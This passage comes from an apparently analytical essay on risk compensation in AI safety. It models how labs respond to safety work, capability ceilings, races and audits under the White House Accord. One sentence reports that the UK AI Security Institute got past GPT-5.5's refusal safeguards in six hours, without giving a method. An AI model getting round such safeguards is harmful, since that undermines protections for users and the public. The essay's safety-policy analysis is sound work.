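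A fall in survival doesn't prove that anyone is worse off by their own standards. As S goes from 1 to 2 to 3 with k = 1, the lab's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.54. The lab can't lose from extra safety, since it could always leave C where it was. But suppose everyone else gets the same value from C but has a k of 10, because they like their lives as they are. Their expected utility falls from 10 to 6.7 to 6.2, because the lab chooses C according to its own lower k.

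### Safety work as a price cut for capability

Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, she will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but she might buy more or fewer potatoes. If she sees the two as nearly interchangeable, she switches from potatoes to carrots. If she likes a fixed ratio of them in her stew, she spends some of the savings on potatoes.

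In the model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Doubling S lets the lab have twice as much capability at any given chance of survival, just as halving the price of carrots lets the shopper buy twice as many for the same money. When k = 0, the lab's utility is P × C, and the temptation to switch from survival to capability exactly cancels the temptation to use some of the gain for survival, so the chance of survival stays the same. When k is positive, the lab gets some utility from surviving even with no capability. This makes survival and capability better substitutes, so the lab chooses more capability and accepts a lower chance of survival. In both cases, funding safety work of this kind increases capability without making the lab more likely to survive.

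The price interpretation doesn't depend on the exponential formula. Trammell's condition for it is that raising S to a higher level S′ lets the lab multiply its capability by some number m, the same for every starting capability, without changing its survival probability. In symbols, P(C, S) = P(mC, S′) for every C. In the exponential case, m is S′/S.

P = 1 − C²/S also meets the condition, with m equal to the square root of S′/S. If k = 0, the lab maximises C − C³/S and chooses C = √(S/3). Then C²/S is one third, so survival is two thirds whatever S is. If k = 1, the lab chooses C = (√(1 + 3S) − 1)/3, and survival is 89% at S = 1, 80% at S = 5 and 75% at S = 16. Safety work still lowers survival in this case, but gradually and never below two thirds. The effect is milder with this formula because the first bit of capability carries almost no risk, so the lab always deploys something and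 never jumps from no deployment to a dangerous one.

Other formulas give harsher results. With P = S/(C + S), which also meets the condition, expected utility keeps rising with C once S exceeds k. The lab then increases capability as far as it can, and the probability of survival falls from one towards zero. The direction of the result is therefore more robust than its size, which depends on a survival curve that nobody has measured.

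Safety work can hardly avoid reducing the added risk from more capability, at least over some range. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so safety work can't improve it there. It improves survival at higher levels of C, so the improvement has to grow, on average, as C rises from zero. It needn't keep growing, though. A measure could help a lot at moderate capability and hardly at all at high capability, and a lab would then have much less reason to respond by going further.

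### What changes when capability has a ceiling

In the basic model, the lab can gain without limit by raising C. In practice, even a lab with no safety worries would stop at some point, because bigger systems cost more and customer demand is limited. Suppose this capability ceiling is 2, and k is still 1. The lab chooses C = S − 1 until S reaches 3 and then stays at C = 2.

| Safety work (S) | Capability without a ceiling | Survival | Capability with a ceiling of 2 | Survival |
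|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 2 | 82% |

Survival is now U-shaped in safety work. It falls until the lab reaches its ceiling, and after that every further safety improvement has its full effect on survival. Trammell compares this to flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Now that flying is common, passengers have little to gain from flying recklessly, so their behaviour would offset little of any further safety work.

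A measure's offset share can therefore depend on its size. Starting from S = 2, the offset share is 1.85 for a measure that raises S to 3, exactly 1 for one that raises it to 4, and 0.29 for one that raises it to 10. Several small measures could each look harmful but be worth having together if their combined effect moves the lab past the bottom of the U. In this example, though, survival never returns to the 100% it had at S = 1.

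Trammell is suspicious of the sharp corner at S = 3, where the lab goes from responding one for one to not responding at all. He expects safety concerns to hold the lab back at least slightly at every level of S. Near the ceiling, the last unit of utility takes a huge increase in capability as engineers measure it, and so presumably a huge increase in risk. The lab therefore stops slightly short of the ceiling, and a safety improvement moves it slightly closer.

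In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones presents a model that can supply the smooth curve. He considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has some chance each year of ending the world, and works out how long society should run it. He assumes that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the algebra is the same as Trammell's, with S equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly hazard and k equal to 6. Jones also considers a utility function with an upper bound, so that even infinite consumption has limited value. The first two rows below are his results, and the others follow from his formulas.

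| Yearly hazard | Total risk accepted, logarithmic utility | Total risk accepted, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 59% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

Halving the AI's danger, from 2% to 1% a year, raises the total risk from zero to one in three with logarithmic utility. In Jones's bounded-utility case, which has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the total risk rises to only 4%, and it peaks at around 5% before falling. With a coefficient of 3, the 4% becomes 2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar split in a model where the danger grows with the economy. If people quickly tire of extra consumption, a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Otherwise the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends heavily on growth.

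The reassuring result in the bounded case assumes that AI only makes people richer. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that if AI also cuts mortality in half, the risk people would accept rises from 4% to 25% or more. A longer life is worth a lot even to someone who already has all the consumption they want. A lab that expects its next system to cure cancer might therefore have a very high ceiling.

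### The objection that labs show little restraint

If a lab is already at its ceiling, it can't respond to safety work by going further. A commenter raised this objection soon after Trammell published his post in May 2024. Large offsets require what the commenter called "meaningful restraint", where labs hold back a lot because of safety, and the commenter didn't see that happening. Perhaps it never will, and the world will develop AI at nearly full speed until AI succeeds or kills everyone. In that case there is no risk compensation, and safety work keeps its full benefit.

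The commenter also thought that much safety work would be useful even if labs did become restrained. When every lab is holding back, the one that worries least is the one that goes ahead, so it helps if labs agree about how large the risks are. A lot of technical safety work helps people agree on this, including on how much risk remains with a given set of safeguards. That work could prevent an outlier from going ahead. A model with one lab and a known survival curve can't represent this effect.

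Trammell mostly agreed about the present. He guessed that safety concerns were not then keeping labs far below their ceilings, but he thought there was a good chance this would change once labs could build systems that promised something close to utopia and also carried large risks. He added that if most safety work so far has helped people to see risks, risk compensation is a reason for most of it to keep doing so.

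The ceiling example shows how the change could happen. At S = 10 with a ceiling of 2, the lab holds nothing back and survival is 82%. If a technical advance raises the ceiling to 20, the lab raises C to 9 and survival drops to 41%. Raising S to 11 would then lower survival slightly further. Someone who measured the offset before the advance would correctly find none, but would be wrong to assume there was still none afterwards. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that there is now at least some restraint, though one decision isn't enough to tell how much. Rivals also change the size of the response. In Gan's race model, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain from more productive safety work.

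*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) prompted a similar dispute. It calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai argues that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains open, so solving one brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's Grok chatbot had called itself MechaHitler. Another thought that people with the right incentives can be very good at not noticing obvious problems. If the sceptics are right, solving a legible problem doesn't bring deployment forward, because leaders weren't waiting for the solution.

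The restraint objection is good, but it applies to a particular lab at a particular time. It is a useful reason for an analyst to find out how much further the lab would go if it were sure that nothing would go wrong.

### Different preferences or different beliefs

Another commenter doubted that labs and safety researchers want different things. Many people in AI safety think that safe, advanced AI would be wonderful, and even someone who cares mostly about the distant future should accept some AI risk, because AI could reduce other existential risks. The commenter expected to have trouble telling a safety researcher's utility function from that of a lab's leaders. On this view, the two groups disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

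Trammell thought he could guess better than chance, from people's values, whether they work on capabilities or safety. He would guess that someone who cares mainly about amazing results within a few decades for people alive today works on capabilities, and that someone who cares about the whole long-run future works on safety. But he accepted that differences in belief could well matter more than differences in values. In the SIEPR article, Jones also suggests that preferences may differ, with AI entrepreneurs perhaps more willing to gamble than the average person.

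This is the earlier distinction between mistakes, which better evidence can correct, and risks that a lab knowingly accepts. The model doesn't show which is more common, but it does show that either a mistaken belief or a low k alone is enough to make the lab choose more capability than other people would want.

### Misperceived safety

A lab that is wrong about the danger doesn't necessarily respond more strongly to safety work. If it always thinks S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. Its systems are then much more dangerous than it believes, but the effect of extra safety work has the same sign as before. The result changes by more than that only if the lab misjudges how much *extra* safety work achieves.

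The table compares four labs, all with k = 1 and no ceiling. The third exaggerates each improvement by acting as if safety work were S², and the fourth acts as if it were √S.

| Actual safety work (S) | Accurate | Believes 2S | Believes S² | Believes √S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 22% | 22% | 81% |
| 4 | 47% | 17% | 2% | 78% |
| 16 | 39% | 14% | below 1% | 83% |

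The lab that exaggerates improvements soon makes a catastrophe almost certain. For the lab that underrates them, the chance of survival falls at first, but after S = 4 further safety work raises it, even with no ceiling. So an improvement a lab underrates can be more valuable than one it appreciates. The extreme case would be an improvement the lab doesn't know about, but Trammell notes that this is rarely possible, because a lab usually has to know about a safety technique to use it.

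The worst kind of misperception occurs when the safeguard does nothing and the lab trusts it. Suppose S stays at 2 but the lab believes it has risen to 4. The lab then moves from C = 1 to C = 3, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. This is the "false sense of security" described earlier. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it about alignment research in an October 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety efforts can backfire. As a partial remedy, one of Trammell's commenters suggested telling people when a project has reduced risk by much less than they think.

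### Which measures the lab offsets least

The table below uses the same model to compare different measures. In each row, the lab starts at S = 2, k = 1 and C = 1, with 61% survival and no natural ceiling. Each measure would raise survival to 78% if the lab left C at 1, a direct effect of 17 points.

| Measure | New C | Survival | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety work that doubles S | 3 | 47% | 1.78 |
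| The same work, with a rule that survival can't fall below 61% | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| The same work, with a cap on C at 2 | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| The same work, with a cap on C at 1 | 1 | 78% | 0 |
| Work that makes only the planned system safer | 1 | 78% | 0 |

**Safety work on systems that labs already plan to deploy.** The last row assumes that the measure does not make systems more capable than the planned one any safer. The lab then has no reason to build them, since they are as dangerous as before and the planned system is now more attractive. Fixing a flaw that only one model has might be an example. A better general method of training models to follow instructions would probably make the next model more tempting too. Trammell doesn't conclude that everyone should avoid work on the most capable systems. If most researchers are already working on the models closest to release, crowding out is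 a bigger worry for extra work on those models.

**Caps on capability.** A cap works only if it is below the level the lab would otherwise choose, and its effect depends heavily on how far below. In the table, a cap at 2 only stops the safety work from backfiring, while a cap at 1 preserves its whole benefit. A ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, such as the 1% that the AI Futures Project has proposed, instead fixes the hazard and lets the delay adjust, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If such a ceiling binds, better safety work mostly lets the lab go further or sooner. An offset share of 1 is then the intended result, and the benefit of the safety work is the extra capability.

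**Evaluations that reveal danger.** Testing a model doesn't make it safer, but it can raise survival by changing what the lab does. An analyst with a fixed baseline would give the test no credit for this. Suppose a lab believes that S is 4 when it is really 2. It chooses C = 3, and survival is 22%. If an evaluation corrects the mistake, the lab cuts C to 1 and survival rises to 61%. All of the 38-point gain comes from the lab's response. If the lab had instead been too pessimistic, believing that S was 1 and deploying nothing risky, the same test would have lowered survival from 100% to 61%. So evaluations deserve a high rank mainly if labs tend to be overconfident, as many people who work on AI safety believe they are.

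General safety work with an offset share of 1.78 can still help if the lab responds slowly enough. Suppose an analyst weighs three years equally, treats each as a separate run of the model, and ignores the chance that a catastrophe cuts the period short. If the lab responds after one year, the average offset share is two thirds of 1.78, or 1.19, and the work does harm. If it responds after 18 months, the average is half of 1.78, or 0.89, and the work helps slightly. Delays also make the offset hard to notice, so a researcher who sees no change in a lab's plans a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

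General safety work backfires most at a lab with a high k. Trammell therefore suggests that if life without AI is better in the United States than in China, the offset might be larger for safety work aimed at American systems. He adds that the reverse holds if the relevant decision-makers in China have the better lives. But a high k helps for work that mainly makes less capable systems safer, because such a lab shifts more readily towards safety when safety requires giving up less capability.

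Wei Dai reaches a similar ranking without a formal model. He thinks that making a hidden problem visible to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, and better than working directly on the solution, because decision-makers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't see and will wait if they do see it. He also warns that work on a hidden problem may be valuable in January and harmful in June if someone has since made that problem visible while others remain hidden. He cites a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve the visible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones. An analyst who accepts that argument should give work on visible problems some credit for the later work it makes possible, even if its immediate effect is to bring a release forward.

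## Modelling a race in which every lab gets the same safety improvement

When researchers publish a safety technique, every lab can use it. The lab in Trammell's model had no rivals and wanted capability only for what that let it do. A lab in a race also wants capability because it helps the lab beat its rivals.

An invented race between two labs shows how much difference this can make. Each lab chooses a capability C, and its chance of winning the market is its share of the two labs' combined capability. The winner deploys its system, and the world survives with probability e^(−C/S), as in Trammell's model. Winning has a fixed value, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. The first lab's expected payoff is then proportional to

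C₁/(C₁ + C₂) × e^(−C₁/S)

The lab does best where 1/C₁ − 1/(C₁ + C₂) = 1/S. If both labs choose the same C, this becomes 1/(2C) = 1/S, so C = S/2. The probability of survival is therefore e^(−1/2), or about 61%, whatever S is.

Suppose a breakthrough raises S from 2 to 4. Survival would rise from 61% to 78% if both labs stayed at C = 1. But each lab doubles its capability to C = 2, which returns survival to 61%, so the offset share is 1. Neither lab benefits, because each still has an even chance of winning. Both would prefer that they stay at C = 1, but if one did, the other could gain by moving to about 1.6.

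### The safety-performance model

Trager and colleagues designed their safety-performance model for this kind of problem. Modeling Cooperation introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever.

The model starts with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance can be safer. Companies then move along the new curve towards more performance and less safety, because each wants to outcompete the others. In the worst case, they end up at the old level of risk.

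Labs can't respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance if they are already at the "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive. This boundary is the capability ceiling from the single-lab model. If it is C = 1.5 in the invented race, raising S from 2 to 3 leaves survival at 61%, because both labs move up to 1.5. Raising S from 3 to 4 then has its full effect, and survival rises to 69%. A small improvement therefore helps most when labs are already at the boundary.

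Modeling Cooperation draws the awkward conclusion that safety research may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety. But a safety improvement might help researchers push the boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then happen even at the boundary, though probably less than at companies far below it.

In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises total risk. This requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and a net rise highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's net rise did not require a contest, but it also depended on safety work that keeps helping as capability rises.

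### Gan's takeoff race

Gan's November 2026 working paper numerically models a race between three identical labs during the takeoff period described earlier. Each lab spends a share x of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. It chooses x once, for the whole period. The end point is the same for every lab, so this choice affects only how fast the lab gets there.

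Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling the amount used for capability research only doubles the pace of that research. Slowing down therefore adds less time than one might expect. If a lab halves x, the share of its computing power used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, the takeoff period goes from 18 months to 22.1.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, Z. (Gan writes it as S, which here already stands for Trammell's safety work.) The stock grows by σ a month, and σ is called the safety yield. The hazard in any month is

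(danger of having the current system + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−Z)

The baseline σ is 0.086, so a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to Z and cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. V, the "value of a month", is the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At 50% research, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percentage points and the longer exposure raises it by about 2.6, so V is about 8.3 percentage points.

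The labs' payoffs need four more symbols:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A lab would rather have its rewards sooner.
- κ is how much the prize depends on arriving early. It is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own if there is no catastrophe. It is 0.5, because the prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps even if it loses.

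A catastrophe at any lab destroys the whole industry's payoff. Now suppose one lab considers arriving a month earlier. Its system accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the cost is V/N. The lab gains r from getting its rewards sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

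V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. Racing labs will accept another month of delay only if it removes at least that much cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs jointly bear the whole hazard. They accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%. The takeoff period lasts 69 months, compared with 18 when labs race, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% instead of 75%.

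The right-hand side of the racing condition doesn't include the safety yield, so better safety research doesn't change the reward for speed. It changes the labs' behaviour only by changing V.

### What labs do when safety research improves

A higher yield has two opposite effects on V. Each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard to remove. At 50% research these effects almost cancel out, so a 10% higher yield lowers V by only 2%. V is then slightly too low to justify the current pace, so the labs speed up until it returns to 8.25%.

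Gan reports results for three higher yields. The offset shares below follow from his risk figures, and the lengths of the takeoff period follow from his formula for arrival dates.

| Safety yield | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share they choose | Takeoff period | Risk after the response | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 18.0 months | 75.0% | – |
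| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 16.9 months | 66.1% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 15.6 months | 59.1% | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95.0% | 14.6 months | 44.0% | 0.29 |

For the 1.25-times yield, the direct effect is 12.0 points and the total effect is 8.9, so the offset share is 1 − 8.9/12.0, or 0.26. For the 1.5-times yield, the effects are 23.9 and 15.9 points, and the offset share is 0.33. For a doubling, they are 43.4 and 31.0 points, and the offset share is 0.29. It is smaller for the doubling than for the 1.5-times yield because the labs reach the 95% cap on computing power for capability research (the other 5% is reserved for safety). Measured in cumulative hazards, the three offset shares are lower, at about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.20.

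The labs' response can also add to the direct effect. At three quarters of the baseline yield, safety researchers learn so slowly that V never reaches the hurdle. The labs spend 95% on research, and the risk is 89.1%. Raising the yield to the baseline would cut the risk to 81.4% if they stayed at 95%, a direct effect of 7.7 points. But the higher yield makes waiting worth more, so they cut research to 50% and the risk drops to 75%. The total effect is 14.1 points, and the offset share is −0.83. With no safety learning at all, V is negative at every pace, and even a common rule wouldn't slow any lab down.

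The three racing labs offset only a quarter to a third of a safety gain, while Trammell's lone lab could offset more than all of it. The main reason is that Trammell's lab could choose a more dangerous system, whereas these labs can only reach the same system sooner. At the baseline yield, even going from 50% to 95% research raises the risk only from 75% to 81.4%. The offset would be larger if better safety research also led labs to build a more dangerous system at the end of the race.

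The same improvement reduces risk much less under a common rule. At 1.25 times the baseline yield, the risk falls by 0.9 points, from 5.8% to 4.9%, compared with 8.9 points in the race. The labs also speed up under the common rule, with research rising from 0.06% to 0.22%, but the absolute gain is small mainly because the risk was already low.

### More safety work and the White House Accord

Labs can also get safer by doing more safety research rather than making it more productive. Gan tests this by requiring every lab to spend a higher share of its computing power on safety:

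| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

He doesn't give the risks with research held at 50%, but his formulas imply about 65% for the 10% safety share and 46% for the 25% share. The labs therefore offset about a quarter of the direct effect in both cases. With a 25% safety share they again hit the limit and have no computing power left for customers.

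Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

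On his reading, the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as it did before. Audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more or better safety research, but the labs would offset some of that benefit by going faster. Turning the accord into law, which its text mentions as a possibility, would make the safety steps binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

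This conclusion seems right for audits that only improve safety work. But the model assumes that labs already know how dangerous their systems are, so it leaves out the slowdown that occurs when an audit corrects an overconfident lab. It also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

Publishing discoveries about capabilities would have a very different effect from publishing safety techniques. If every lab immediately published all its capabilities research, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's work would speed up all the others. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. He notes that real open-source releases would achieve less, because they come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals.

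### How far to trust the numbers

These results come from one author's working paper, and its inputs are a scenario rather than estimates. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% on research and chose κ to match. So the model can't predict how fast labs will race. It is more useful for working out how labs already racing at a certain speed would respond to a change.

The response depends a lot on that starting speed. With four or five labs, or with κ twice as high, the labs already spend 95% on research, and a safety improvement can't make them go any faster. The same is true with the original κ if the takeoff period lasts 12 months or less at 50% research. Two labs spend only 11% on research, so they have more room to speed up.

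Because each lab picks one research share for the whole period, it can't race early and slow down for the last few months, when most of the danger comes. The model also doesn't let labs cut their own safety work when outside researchers do more. Such crowding out could make the true offset larger. On the other hand, labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs need revenue and would be reluctant to stop serving customers, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

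### Can a safety gain start a race?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, where the firms' top speed is 1. Only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold can a disaster happen, at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits. Firms "race" if they always go at top speed and "pace" if they advance together along the threshold.

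A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

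The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together rather than pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both are better off racing. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm is better off slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

A safety gain can therefore start a race. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard above the threshold is 0.6, and the firms are pacing, so there is no risk of disaster. Then a better way to contain misbehaving AI systems lowers the hazard to 0.4. Pacing breaks down, and if the firms care little enough about the distant future, they race. The chance of a disaster in the first unit of time rises from zero to 33%. The direct effect was zero because the firms weren't exposed to the hazard, so the offset share is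 undefined. If the firms had already been racing at a hazard of 0.6, the same improvement would have cut the risk from 45% to 33%, with no offset.

Faster safety progress has the opposite effect on the firms' incentives. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the hazard is 0.4, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing becomes possible again. A higher g lets firms pace at a higher speed, so they give up less by not racing. But it may not be enough to end a race, because when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, constant racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

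So an analyst should separate work that makes it less deadly for labs to get ahead of safety research from work that helps safety research keep up. Raising the safety yield in Gan's model does some of both, which may be why it slows the labs when the yield starts low and speeds them up when the yield starts at the baseline.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could help. Audits might slow a race in this way too, but rivals would have to learn the results, and the White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

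### The number of labs and what they have to lose

The labs in Gan's game have a fixed safety budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

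They find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk that AGI brings catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can increase both safety and speed, but it raises that risk if there are more. This may matter for shared safety improvements, since a technique that gives the same protection with less computing power frees up resources. If firms treat these like any other extra resources, a small industry might put enough of them into safety to add to the technique's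 benefit, while a crowded one would offset some of it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied resources rather than safety techniques, so applying their result this way is only a guess.

Whether adding competitors makes labs more reckless depends on the model. In Gan's main version, labs contribute equal shares of a fixed total hazard, and each extra lab makes the others race harder. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs can slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), a group of players all die if their activity passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, and adding more players reduces recklessness. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable, so a safety improvement that reassured everyone else might change very little.

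*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI (2023)* finds that subsidies targeted at safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety if their competitors are almost as safety-conscious.

The models also differ on whether extreme danger stops anyone from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep earning profits even if they are behind, a large enough hazard rules out constant racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, countries race for a decisive strategic advantage even when the shared catastrophe would be existential, because coming second already means certain doom.

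The results in Gan's model also depend on how much the loser keeps. If the prize is a quarter of what the labs stand to own, rather than half, and κ stays the same, they spend 8.4% on research and the risk is 48.7%. If it is three quarters, they spend 95% and the risk is 81.4%. A shared safety improvement could make labs go much faster when the prize is small, but they have little room to speed up when it is large.

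## Modelling how rivals respond when one lab slows down or adds safeguards

Many safety measures put a lab at a disadvantage unless its rivals adopt them too. A lab that spends an extra three months testing a model, or turns down a profitable use of it, gives up time or revenue that its rivals keep. The rivals might then speed up to take the lead, ease off because they face less competitive pressure, or copy the measure. They might also carry on as before and pick up the first lab's customers.

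Suppose two labs have 50 million customers each, and every million customers add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Each lab then contributes 5 points, for a total of 10. Lab A adds a costly safeguard that cuts its risk per million customers to 0.04 points. If nothing else changes, A's contribution drops to 2 points, so the direct effect is a 3-point reduction in risk.

| Lab B's response | Lab A's risk | Lab B's risk | Total effect | Offset share |
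|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 3 points | 0 |
| Speeds up to take the lead | 2 | 7 | 1 point | 0.67 |
| Eases off | 2 | 4 | 4 points | −0.33 |
| Copies the safeguard | 2 | 2 | 6 points | −1 |
| Behaves as before, but gains half of A's customers | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 |

An analyst who uses a fixed baseline credits the safeguard with 3 points in every row. That is too much if B speeds up or gains customers, and too little if B slows down or copies the safeguard.

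The response in the last row is easy to miss. An analyst who saw that B's conduct hadn't changed could conclude that nobody responded, even though customers did. In this example, losing customers can't make the safeguard harmful, because even if all of them moved to B, they would only return to the old risk of 0.1 points per million. But if B's risk had been 0.2 points per million from the start, the safeguard would do net harm once 19 million of A's 50 million customers had left. So it matters a lot whether rivals are more dangerous than the lab was before it adopted the safeguard.

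Rivals don't always copy restraint. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, while Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos, a model with similar or slightly better hacking abilities. OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI might well have released GPT-5.5 whatever Anthropic did. In that case the release wasn't a response to Anthropic's restraint, but it still reduced what that restraint could achieve.

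### One lab slows down in a three-lab race

In the race described earlier, three labs each put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan also works out what happens if one lab commits to a lower share and the other two choose their best response. In the most extreme case, the first lab drops to 0.06%, the share that a common rule would set. Its rivals respond by cutting their shares to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

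Gan doesn't give the risk with the rivals held at 50%, but it follows from his formula, which averages the three labs' cumulative hazards:

1. If all three labs are at 50%, the risk is 75%, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386.
2. If all three are at 0.06%, the risk is 5.83%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.060.
3. With one slow lab and two fast ones, the average is (0.060 + 1.386 + 1.386) ÷ 3, or 0.944.
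4. The risk is 1 − e^(−0.944), or about 61%.

The direct effect is therefore about 14 points and the total effect 18, for an offset share of about −0.3. Here a fixed baseline gives too little credit. In the same model, the labs cancelled a quarter to a third of a safety improvement that they all shared, so an analyst can't apply the offset share from one kind of measure to another.

| First lab's research share | Rivals' share after responding | Risk if rivals stay at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three labs adopt the first lab's share |
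|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals ease off in all three cases, though only slightly in the last two. One lab's restraint achieves 27–30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab.

Slowing down also puts that lab at a large disadvantage. By Gan's formulas, a lab at 0.06% finishes the takeoff period after 69 months, while its rivals finish after about 20. The slower lab's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from one third to about 1%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge of this kind would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

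### When rivals ease off and when they speed up

If one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win, which has two opposite effects on the rival's incentive to hurry. Extra speed raises a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so a lab whose chance rises from one third towards one half gains more from each month it saves. But because it is more likely to win, it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to hurry.

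Let p be a lab's chance of winning, and let z be the prize divided by the lab's stake, meaning the business it keeps even if it loses. The contest's reward for arriving a month earlier, as a proportion of what the lab expects to own, is κ (how much the prize depends on arriving early) multiplied by

g = zp(1 − p) ÷ (1 + zp)
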